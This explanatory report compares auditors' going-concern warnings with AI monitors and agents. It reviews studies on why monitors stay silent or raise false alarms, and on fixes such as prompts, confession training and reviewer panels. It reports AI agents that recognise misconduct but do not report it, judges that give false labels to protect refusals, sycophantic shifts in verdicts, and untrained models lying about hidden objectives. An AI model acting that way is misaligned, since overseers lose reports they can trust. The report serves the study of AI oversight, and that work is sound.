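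Sycophancy is the best-known candidate. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Wang cites Sharma and colleagues (2023) as finding that these ratings favor agreement with the user. Wang also cites evidence that such tuning makes models more sycophantic under sustained pressure, while larger size and training in reasoning make them more resistant.

Sycophancy makes a monitor lenient only if the person it is trying to please seems to want good news. An operator who asks a monitor to look for problems may get false alarms, as Greenblatt found. In Wang's experiment, sycophancy could explain why Sonnet 5.5 shifted its judgment in whichever direction the partner favoured. It can't by itself explain why Sonnet ignored the CFO or why the GPT-6 models shifted almost only towards caution.

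Sycophancy can also be hard to detect by comparing a monitor's reasoning with its verdict. Feng and colleagues (2026), whom Wang also cites, found that reasoning made models' final decisions less sycophantic but could hide sycophancy behind flawed justifications.

### When silence is the default

Another candidate is omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when that leads to the worse outcome. A monitor with this bias might stay silent because raising a flag means taking an action.

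In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias with 218 moral dilemmas, each written in two versions with opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a doctor learns that a colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients. The first version asks whether the doctor should report the colleague. In the second, a report will go ahead unless the doctor withdraws it, and the question is whether to withdraw it. A model that favors reporting should answer yes and then no, and a model that opposes it should answer no and then yes. The researchers counted a pair of answers as omission bias when both were no, because the model then accepted the default each time.

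The rate averaged 30% across eight models, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of five further models, had a rate of 18%. These figures exaggerate how common the bias is, because the team selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagreed. On a random sample from the wider pool of dilemmas, the average for the original eight models was about 17%.

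Llama 3.1 70B answered no to both versions of the medicine dilemma. When Lee and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, its answers became consistent, but they favoured not reporting. Removing omission bias won't make a model report something if it rates reporting as harmful on balance.

Across the eight models, step-by-step reasoning cut the average rate of omission bias from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of the opposite error, choosing to act in both versions, from 6% to 14%. Asking models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised omission bias to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that models often start by preferring inaction, and that their later reasoning justifies that choice.

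Omission bias is unlikely to matter much for a monitor that has to give a verdict on every transcript, since "pass" and "flag" take the same effort. It could matter more for an agent that has to stop its work and choose to report. This may be one reason the models in Golchin and Wetter's experiment reported themselves so much more often when they had to use a reporting tool. But a model required to use the tool can also infer that somebody wants a report, so that experiment can't isolate the bias. Lee and colleagues did not test monitors or examine whether training causes the bias.

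### Agents that refuse but don't report

Training might also weaken reporting by never rewarding it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation, with one agent as chief executive and up to eight specialists. The agents worked to a deadline and shared a reward based on the group's results.

The team tested versions of the model from ten stages of training in three simulated scenarios, running each scenario 30 times per stage. In one, a company wanted engineers to sign a doctored safety report on a product that was a fire risk. In another, agents had the chance to take control from a human committee. In the third, which drew on the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, other agents pressed the tested agents to join a cyberattack to get credit for an unsolvable task.

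At least 99% of the engineer agents refused to sign the report at every stage, and no agent took control from the committee or joined the attack. These good results don't show whether the agents told anyone outside the group.

| What Zarov and colleagues counted | Step 50 | Lowest point | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who refused to sign and also told the regulator | 68% | 36% | 53% |
| Takeover runs with a report to the inspector-general | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
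| Cyberattack runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0% | 0% |

Reports to the regulator recovered to 68% by step 190 and then fell again, and the difference between the first and last stages isn't statistically significant. In the other two scenarios, reporting fell sharply and never recovered.

Failure to recognise the problem can't explain most of this. In the cyberattack scenario, agents considered alerting the evaluations team in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, but hardly any runs produced a report from step 150 onwards. The share that considered it fell to 70% at step 200. This is some of the clearest evidence of AI agents recognising serious misconduct and not reporting it, though these agents were members of the group, not assigned to monitor it.

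Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training did not reward it. In the threshold formula, C_miss is zero if training never penalises silence, so even a small disadvantage to reporting makes silence the better choice, however sure the agent is that there is a problem. The deadline may have created that disadvantage, because messaging an outsider takes time away from the task. But the team did not train a comparison version with a reward for reporting, so the explanation is untested. It also does not easily explain why the engineers' reporting recovered under the same kind of training.

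Diffusion of responsibility, where people are less likely to act when others could, could also be involved. In Arslan's supply-chain experiment, agents showed no sign of being more reluctant to raise alarms when a task was divided among more companies. But the Avalon-M1 agents had trained together for a shared reward, so they may behave differently.

### Could a model issue the warning itself?

The most direct way to compare AI agents with auditors would be to have a language model decide which companies should get a going-concern warning, then compare its missed and false warnings with those of the companies' real auditors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a more limited role, in which the model gathers evidence about loan terms and forecasts, stress-tests the client's finances, and argues against the auditor's view. A person still issues the opinion. The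 paper only proposes this arrangement, so it provides no error rates for the model.

A fair test would need companies whose fate became known only after the model was trained, because a model that has read about Carillion's collapse doesn't have to predict it. The test would also need a realistic share of companies that survived, and the model should give a private probability as well as an opinion.

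### The auditor's reasons, one by one

Some of the auditor's reasons for silence have closer parallels in experiments that weren't about auditing. An auditor may stay silent for fear of destroying the client. Similarly, Lynch and colleagues found Claude judges giving false labels to protect ethical refusals. In both cases an accurate report could harm something the reporter wants to protect, though the judges were protecting conduct they considered right rather than a company's survival.

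Fear of blame can instead push auditors to warn too often. Golchin and Wetter's models likewise reported too much when their evaluation depended on using a reporting tool.

Auditors can also sincerely interpret unclear evidence in the client's favour. METR's analysis agents and the models that overrated their own patches were similarly lenient. But Bazerman and colleagues traced the human bias to whose side the auditor was on, and neither AI study varied that. Researchers could test this directly by telling some monitors that they work for the monitored agent's developer and others that they work for an outside regulator, then showing them all the same transcript.

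| Cause of silence in auditors | Closest evidence from AI agents | Does the cause carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from a superior | The partner shifted most settings in Wang's experiment | Supported, though some models moved almost only towards caution |
| Pressure from the client | Strong models ignored the CFO, but Krishnan's auditors sometimes accepted an argued reply | Contradicted for bare objections, supported for arguments |
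| Fees, jobs and promotion | Inducements made agents yield less | Contradicted for hints of a job or promotion |
| Fear of causing harm | Lynch and colleagues' judges gave false labels to protect refusals | Supported for some Claude models |
| Sincere misreading in the client's favour | METR's analysts and models reviewing their own patches were too lenient | Similar behaviour, but the cause is untested |
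| Penalties for checks that find nothing | Reporting declined in two Avalon-M1 scenarios when training did not reward it | Untested |

Auditors' fear of losing the client is hard to place in this table because a model can't lose business, although the people who run it can replace it. Monitors differ so much in how readily they flag problems that a team tired of false alarms could get one that flags fewer by switching models or rewording the prompt. This would resemble opinion shopping, and experiments that put pressure only on the model can't detect it.

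## What has made auditors more willing to report bad news?

The best evidence on how to make auditors report bad news comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India. The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, and false reports fell sharply. The evidence on going-concern warnings is weaker because it mostly compares auditors before and after a scandal or a change in the law. American auditors gave more warnings after the scandals of 2001 and 2002, but the effect had disappeared by 2006.

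### Auditors the client could not choose

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, at 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories. The law required each plant to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

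Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
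- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of those plants without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare audit reports with independent measurements under both systems.

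| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Excess in the auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new one, the figure was about 5%.

The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne dust, 73% of auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Under the new system the shares were 39% and 14%, so some false reporting continued.

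The new system doesn't seem to have pushed auditors into exaggerating pollution. On average, their readings were still slightly lower than the rechecks. There may have been some false alarms, but not enough to outweigh the remaining under-reporting.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore can't have come just from better auditors joining the scheme. These firms could measure pollution properly, but under the old system they had little reason to do so or to report what they found.

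About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured the plants' pollution themselves. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and nearly all of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and reducing the influence of their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

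Only the worst polluters responded, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power and water in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

### Which part of the package worked?

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that some would have failed alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business, even with rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers, or accept a bribe from the plant.

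In the threshold formula from the start of this report, random assignment and central payment reduce what an auditor loses by reporting bad news, because the plant can no longer replace the auditor or withhold the fee. Rechecks increase what an auditor loses by staying silent about a violation. The higher fee may have increased that loss further, since an auditor excluded from the scheme would lose better-paid work.

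Some separate evidence supports paying auditors according to accuracy. When this began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, even though it had been falling during the first year. But the researchers did not randomly withhold the accuracy pay from some auditors, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also supports rechecks. Audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that those plants could be rechecked too.

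In Gujarat, auditors earned more for accurate reports, whether the plant was clean or dirty. A bonus for each violation would have given them a reason to invent some. The pay formula also averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the rechecks, so random errors in both directions tended to cancel out, but consistently low readings did not.

This kind of pay also avoids the outcome effect, in which supervisors give auditors lower ratings for sensible checks that find nothing. An auditor who took a proper sample and found no violation still earned the accuracy bonus.

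Financial auditing is harder to reform in this way because nobody can check a company's chance of survival by measuring it again, as a college can with a chimney's emissions ten days later. A reviewer can check whether the auditor collected enough evidence and reasoned sensibly from it, but that takes judgment. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

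The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors.

### More warnings after Enron, for a while

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the scandal destroyed the reputation of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The following year Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB to inspect and discipline audit firms. Auditors faced much closer attention from regulators, politicians and the press.

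Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005), in *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions*, studied 226 financially stressed American companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Auditors were more likely to have warned about these companies after December 2001 than before.

The American economy was recovering from a recession in 2002 and 2003, which could have affected the kind of companies that failed. The researchers therefore also looked at 93 companies that went bankrupt during an earlier recovery, in 1991 and 1992, and found that auditors had warned about fewer of them. Changes in the companies' financial condition didn't fully explain the increase in warnings either, which suggests that auditors had changed how they decided whether to warn.

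A study of bankrupt companies can't show whether false warnings also increased, because every company in it failed. Myers, Schmidt and Wilkins (2013), in *An Investigation of Recent Changes in Going Concern Reporting Decisions*, included companies that survived and found different changes at large and small audit firms. Smaller firms gave more warnings both to companies that later failed and to companies that didn't, as we would expect if they had simply lowered their threshold for warning.

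The largest firms gave fewer false warnings without missing more failures. A change in their threshold for warning can't easily explain this by itself, so they probably got better at telling which companies were in danger. Foster and Ward also found that after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, audit opinions became more useful for predicting which distressed companies would go bankrupt. The Act required more extensive audit work, which may have given auditors better evidence.

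The increase in warnings didn't last. Feldmann and Read (2010) examined the last audit opinions of 565 companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2008. The share with a warning rose sharply in 2002 and 2003, then fell back to its level before Enron's collapse. Rickling and colleagues still detected the effect in 2004 and 2005, but not in 2006 and 2007.

Public attention explains the extra warnings better than the new rules do, because it was most intense just after the scandals. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act was still in force in 2006, and the PCAOB was still inspecting audit firms, so an effect caused by the rules should have lasted longer. Rickling and colleagues also found extra warnings during the 2008 financial crisis, and these lasted only about two years after it ended.

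### What happened when lawsuits became less of a threat

A change in the opposite direction came in 1995, when Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which made auditors less vulnerable to lawsuits by investors. If fear of lawsuits encourages warnings, auditors should have given fewer warnings afterwards.

Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) studied 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. Auditors had warned about 59% of those that failed before the Act took effect and 45% of those that failed afterwards.

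The change was concentrated among companies with relatively low financial stress. Auditors had more leeway in these cases, according to a Journal of Accountancy article about the study. An auditor can hardly avoid warning about a company that has run out of money and defaulted on its loans, whatever the risk of a lawsuit, but the penalties for being wrong matter more when the evidence is mixed.

This is fairly good evidence that the threat of lawsuits makes auditors warn more, although other things also changed in the late 1990s. The study covered only bankrupt companies, so it can't show whether the Act also reduced false warnings. Rickling and colleagues cite two later studies with different results. One found fewer warnings from both large and small firms after the Act, and the other found a decline only at the large ones.

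### Do inspections help?

Inspections are the closest thing in financial auditing to the rechecks in Gujarat. PCAOB inspectors review a sample of an audit firm's work and publish reports on the deficiencies they find. The PCAOB inspects smaller firms once every three years.

Gramling, Krishnan and Zhang (2011) found that smaller audit firms became more likely to give going-concern warnings after an unfavourable inspection report, according to a summary by Abbott, Boland and colleagues in *What's in a Name?*. This suggests that criticism from a regulator can change auditors' behaviour, but the extra warnings may have gone to healthy companies as well as failing ones.

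In the Gujarat rechecks, engineering colleges took the readings that auditors were supposed to have taken, so they could tell when a reported reading was wrong. Inspectors, by contrast, mostly review how the auditor did the work, and by then the company may already have failed or recovered.

### Would regular changes of auditor help?

Some reformers want to force companies to change auditors every few years. An auditor who will soon lose the client has fewer future fees to protect, and a new auditor may notice problems that the old one had got used to. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, testified in favour of mandatory rotation when Congress was considering the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

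American evidence gives reason to doubt that forcing companies to change auditors more often would reduce missed warnings. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) studied companies that went bankrupt from 1996 to 1998 and found more missed warnings in the early years of an auditor's relationship with a client than in later years. New auditors may not know a company well enough to see how much trouble it is in, and more frequent changes would put more companies in those early years.

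But most of those companies had chosen when to change auditors, and some may have been looking for a more lenient one. If so, opinion shopping could explain some of the missed warnings, and the result would be weaker evidence about forced changes. Still, a company forced to change could also look for a lenient auditor if it could choose the replacement.

However, Abbott and colleagues cite Carey and Simnett (2006) for the finding that auditors give fewer warnings when they have worked with a client for longer. New auditors could both give more warnings and miss more failures if they were worse at choosing which companies to warn about. But the two studies used different measures and samples, so this may not explain why their results differ.

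Gujarat's old system barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could remove the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. Auditors still reported many plants as compliant when they were in violation, because plants chose the next auditor and a reputation for leniency helped a firm get hired.

### Putting a name to the opinion

Since 31 January 2017, American audit firms have had to disclose the name of the partner in charge of each public company's audit. Supporters expected partners to take more care if their own reputations were at stake. Audit firms objected that partners would fear being sued and become too cautious, which would mean more warnings.

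Abbott and colleagues studied 1,984 annual audits of distressed companies that had not received a warning the year before. The share that received one fell from 6.2% before the rule to 5.0% afterwards. At the Big Four, it fell from 4.4% to 2.9%. After the researchers controlled for the companies' condition, the decline was statistically significant at the Big Four but not at other firms. The difference between the two groups was not significant, so these results are weak evidence that the rule affected them differently.

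The researchers conclude that partners became more accurate, partly because fewer of the companies without a warning went bankrupt. Their figures don't clearly support this.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that went bankrupt | 23 | 8 |
| Bankrupt companies with no warning | 19 (83%) | 7 (88%) |
| Companies with a warning | 64 | 48 |
| Warned companies that did not go bankrupt | 60 (94%) | 47 (98%) |

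The number of missed warnings fell because far fewer companies went bankrupt. Auditors still failed to warn about more than four-fifths of those that did. False warnings fell from about 6% to 5% of surviving companies, but a slightly larger share of the warnings turned out to be false. There were too few bankruptcies for these changes to be strong evidence that accuracy improved or got worse. The stock market also rose faster in 2017 than in 2016, so auditors may have had better reasons to expect companies to survive.

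Experiments on naming audit partners have also had conflicting results. Abbott and colleagues describe one in which naming partners made them accept more aggressive accounting, apparently by weakening their commitment to the profession, and another in which it made their reports more accurate.

### Making managers go first

Regulators can also change what companies and auditors have to report. Since late 2016, the American accounting rule ASC 205-40 has required managers to judge whether their company can survive for a year after it issues its accounts. Previously, only the auditor had to make a formal assessment. If managers find substantial doubt about the company's survival, they must also judge whether their plans will probably remove it. They have to disclose the problem either way, but they must state that substantial doubt remains only if they conclude that the plans probably won't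 remove it.

This can confuse readers, as happened with the retailer Sears. In its 2016 annual report, Sears disclosed substantial doubt about its survival but said its plans were enough to remove it. Its auditor gave an opinion with no going-concern warning. Some newspapers reported that Sears and its auditor disagreed, but Abbott and colleagues point out that both had accepted that the plans would keep Sears going. Sears was still operating at the end of 2017 but later went bankrupt.

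Abbott and colleagues found no case among the companies they studied in which managers and auditors reached different final conclusions. This is hard to interpret, because the two sides discuss the accounts before publishing them. Auditors may have persuaded reluctant managers to admit problems, or managers may have persuaded auditors that their plans would work.

It is also unclear whether the rule reduced missed or false warnings. It took effect at almost the same time as the partner-naming rule, so the fall in warnings could be due to either rule or to neither. Abbott and colleagues found no significant increase in companies disclosing plans to raise money or cut spending, and allowing for these plans didn't change their main result.

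The rule may have made it riskier for auditors to stay silent. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* describes two experiments in which people acting as jurors considered a company that had failed without a warning from its auditor. They blamed the auditor more when managers had disclosed substantial doubt, because they thought the auditor should have foreseen the failure. Even when managers had disclosed nothing, jurors blamed the auditor more under the new rule than under the old one.

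Jurors were less likely to blame an auditor who had discussed the company's survival as a "critical audit matter", a part of the report that describes especially difficult issues in the audit. This may encourage auditors to disclose risks they would otherwise leave out. But it could also make it safer for an auditor who should warn of substantial doubt to mention the problem without giving that warning.

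### Making every auditor say something

Under the current American standard, auditors can leave a company's survival out of the audit report if they have no substantial doubt about it. A revised international standard removes that option. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2025), whose standards are used in many countries outside the United States, announced the change in response to corporate failures that raised questions about auditors' responsibilities.

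The standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. If a company's financial year matches the calendar year, its first audit under the standard will cover 2027, and the report will usually appear in 2028.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025) requires the audit report to have a section headed "Going Concern" when the auditor finds no serious uncertainty about the company's survival. The section must say that it was appropriate for managers to prepare the accounts on the assumption that the company would continue, and that the audit found no material uncertainty about this. It must also say that these conclusions rest on evidence available up to the date of the report and do not guarantee the company's survival.

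If there is a material uncertainty, the auditor must report it under a separate heading. For listed companies, the auditor must also explain how they evaluated managers' assessment, both in this case and when managers needed significant judgment to conclude that there was no material uncertainty. The standard makes exceptions when the auditor can't give an opinion on the accounts, or decides that managers were wrong to assume that the company would continue.

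The standard changes the audit work as well as the report. Auditors must identify signs of trouble before considering managers' plans for dealing with them, which may make a reassuring plan less likely to affect how they see the evidence. They must not favour evidence that supports managers' view. They must also ask managers to look at least twelve months beyond the date the company approves its accounts. If a company approves its December accounts in March, this period ends about three months later than the one American auditors have to consider.

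Auditors with serious doubts will no longer be able to stay silent. They will have to either disclose their doubts or sign a statement that there is no material uncertainty. Some auditors may be less willing to make a false statement than to leave out a warning. But if nearly every report contains the same reassuring words, auditors may start to sign them routinely and readers may stop noticing them.

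British audit reports already have to include a similar conclusion. *Snapshot 5*, from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), covers 396 reports issued in 2021 on larger listed companies. Only 7 (2%) warned of material uncertainty. Another 57 (14%) discussed survival as a "key audit matter", the British equivalent of a critical audit matter. The FRC notes that the compulsory conclusion doesn't help readers tell riskier companies from safer ones, because every report has to include it. The figures don't show whether the requirement changed how often auditors gave warnings, since they cover only one year.

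### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence for their effects rather than the possible size of those effects. The Gujarat experiment comes first because random assignment rules out most other explanations, although its results concern pollution. The studies of public scrutiny and lawsuits come next because they found clear changes in warnings about failing companies and controlled for the companies' condition. The new international standard comes last because it has not yet taken effect, so its low rank is not evidence that it will fail.

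| Measure | Main evidence | Missed problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay, rechecks and accuracy pay together | Randomised experiment | Fell sharply | No sign of an overall increase |
| Public scrutiny and reform after 2001 | Several before-and-after studies | Fell for about four years | Rose at smaller firms, fell at the largest |
| Threat of lawsuits | Comparison before and after a law reduced the threat | Rose when the threat fell | Not measured |
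| Inspections | Smaller firms gave more warnings after criticism | Unclear | Unclear |
| Naming the partner | Before-and-after study with 31 bankruptcies | No clear change in the rate | No clear change |
| Regular changes of auditor | Studies of how long auditors had served their clients | May rise | Unclear |
| Making managers assess survival first | Took effect at almost the same time as partner naming | Unclear | Unclear |
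| A compulsory statement in every report | New international rule not yet in force | Unknown | Unknown |

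## Which changes make AI monitors report more, and at what cost?

Adding one sentence to an AI monitor's instructions can make it report more. Catching more real problems without a matching rise in false alarms is harder. Some simple changes have shown promise, such as having the monitor judge in a fresh conversation, hiding the agents' own conclusions from it, and reminding it not to treat confidence as evidence. Instructing the monitor to work through the evidence before giving a verdict has also reduced errors. Training can help too, but much of the evidence comes from small models and from faults that researchers planted.

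### Telling the reviewer to expect a fault

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same code with different instructions. The main test set had 435 C and C++ functions with security flaws, each paired with a harmless version. Asking the models to identify violations of secure-coding guidelines raised the share of flaws they caught by an average of 16 percentage points compared with a neutral request.

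Across all the models and wordings, each extra point in the catch rate came with about one extra point in the false-alarm rate. About half of the flags were right whatever the wording, which is what random flagging would achieve on this set. The models could barely tell the paired versions apart, so changing their threshold for flagging could only reduce missed problems by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

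Some of the extra catches were also correct by luck. In one condition, GPT-5.2 flagged nine flawed functions that it had passed under the neutral prompt, but it clearly identified the real flaw in only two of them.

Mentioning the harm from false alarms had a larger effect. When the prompt said that correctly identifying safe code prevents unnecessary delays, the share of flaws the models caught was 25 points lower than with the neutral prompt. An operator who adds a line about wasted reviewer time could make a monitor much more lenient without intending to. A warning about the damage from a missed flaw made almost no difference.

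A narrower instruction to check other tools' findings may help when a monitor relies on them. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a DeepSeek model disputed 80% of a code-scanning tool's false alarms but only 28% of its false assurances that code was safe. When the prompt explicitly asked the model to check the tool's claims, it disputed both at about the same rate.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed 114 circuit designs, each in a correct and a faulty version. The models were mostly too strict. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the faults, but false-alarm rates across all 12 ranged from 2% to 59%.

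In the standard format, the models gave a verdict and then a reason. Mahmud reversed the order and told the models to trace the circuit's logic step by step. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points for three of the models, mostly by cutting false alarms. Changing only the order raised accuracy by 8 points on average, but adding only the instruction didn't raise it, apparently because the models rarely changed a verdict they had already written.

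In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, passed a circuit and then explained why it was faulty. Putting the reasoning before the verdict fixed all 15, so the format is a more likely cause than reluctance to report problems.

Asking for evidence doesn't always reduce false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, requiring quoted evidence increased false alarms for three of four monitors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that requiring a citation for each complaint cut them only modestly, from 3.36 to 2.88. Telling the judge what the work was required to do had the largest effect, reducing false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer.

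Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, in simulated customer-support work. When told to check each step, a mid-sized Qwen model caught every fault of the four types that left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged, and it flagged none of 100 clean runs. When the model saw the same steps but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

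With the step-by-step instruction, the Qwen model still missed most cases in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply. A smaller Llama model given the same instruction flagged all 100 clean runs.

Measuring false alarms only as a share of all flags can also mislead. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags on clean machine-learning papers from 12 to 9. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

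### Rewarding a model for confessing

Another approach is to train the monitored agent to admit its faults, which gives the monitor more evidence. In its 2025 work on "confessions", OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task.

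Suppose a model earns 10 points by cheating. If it would lose those points by admitting this, training favours silence. If the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the model keeps whatever its answer earned and gets more for an honest confession. This removes *d*, the reporter's loss from a correct warning, from the threshold formula.

According to the same account, the trained models rarely failed to admit misbehaviour, but it gives no rate of false confessions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted fault "confessed" to specific, alarming goals, and the goals it named depended largely on the question. That model had not received OpenAI's training, so the example shows only that a detailed confession isn't proof.

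Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual mistakes and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The trained models achieved an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, which means about four misses and false alarms combined for every 100 correct detections. Models without this training lied and scored 0. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, found that far less harm went undetected after they trained agents to report their own covert misbehaviour.

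Developers could reward a monitor in the same way, by asking after each verdict whether it had left out any doubts, but these results don't show whether that would work. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper, *Loss of Oversight*, describes most training of this kind as early-stage. The experts disagreed about whether it would carry over to real use, since a model might learn to be honest only when it seems to be in training.

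### Training reviewers on planted faults

Developers can also train the monitor on work with known faults, and the size of each reward affects what it learns. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained reviewers of coding agents with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for either kind of error. With equal penalties, a reviewer learns to flag work only when the chance of a fault is above 50%. In the earlier worked example, the threshold for the public was under 5%.

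Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when nobody can verify a verdict that nothing is wrong. One failed run can prove that a program is faulty, but a few successful runs can't prove that it is correct. The researchers trained two small code models on programs, half of which had a planted bug. A model earned *b* for answering "correct", even when that answer was wrong. It earned *r* for answering "buggy" and giving an input that made the program fail, and nothing if the program didn't fail on that input.

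If the model's proposed inputs work with probability *p*, trying to prove a bug earns *pr* on average, while "correct" always earns *b*. Reporting a bug therefore pays better when

*pr* > *b*.

One of the models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*.

When *pr* was 0.95 times *b*, the models ended up flagging at most 3% of the buggy programs. At twice *b*, they kept reporting bugs and accepted 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training. At three times *b*, they flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy programs but accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct ones. The models never earned anything for calling a correct program buggy, so the extra false alarms were a side effect of what they had learned on buggy programs. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model on buggy programs alone, it soon called every correct program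 buggy.

They also examined models that had stopped reporting problems after training on a similar logic task. A simple detector, fitted to the model's internal states before that training, could still separate cases with problems from those without very well afterwards. Training had changed what the models reported much more than what they could distinguish. More capable monitors may respond differently, but this is direct evidence that poorly chosen rewards can teach a model not to report problems.

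### What extra reviewers add

Suppose that each of three reviewers misses 20% of problems and flags 5% of sound cases. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses a problem when at least two of them miss it, which happens in

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases.

The reviewers might instead share a blind spot, so that all three miss the same 15% of problems and each independently misses another 5%. The table also shows the results if one reviewer's flag is enough.

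| | Problems missed | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three, independent errors | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Majority of three, shared blind spot | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three, shared blind spot | 15.0% | 14.3% |

When reviewers share the blind spot, accepting any reviewer's flag nearly triples the false alarms and removes only a quarter of the misses. If a bias makes each reviewer miss more than half of some kind of problem, a majority vote can miss even more. For example, a majority vote of three independent reviewers who each miss 60% would miss 65%.

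Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if the errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. People also disagree about many of these sentences, but Kohli found a similar overlap when models chose the better of two answers.

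*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the errors the judges shared. Asking one model several times adds even less. When Mahmud took five samples from each of three models, each model's five votes were identical on 93–94% of the designs, and voting did not improve accuracy. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from three samples.

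Panels can also agree on a false alarm. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to attack the finding, that unanimously agreed there was a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. When a monitor can run the code or query the database, doing so may help more than adding another reader.

### Paying auditors unless they miss something

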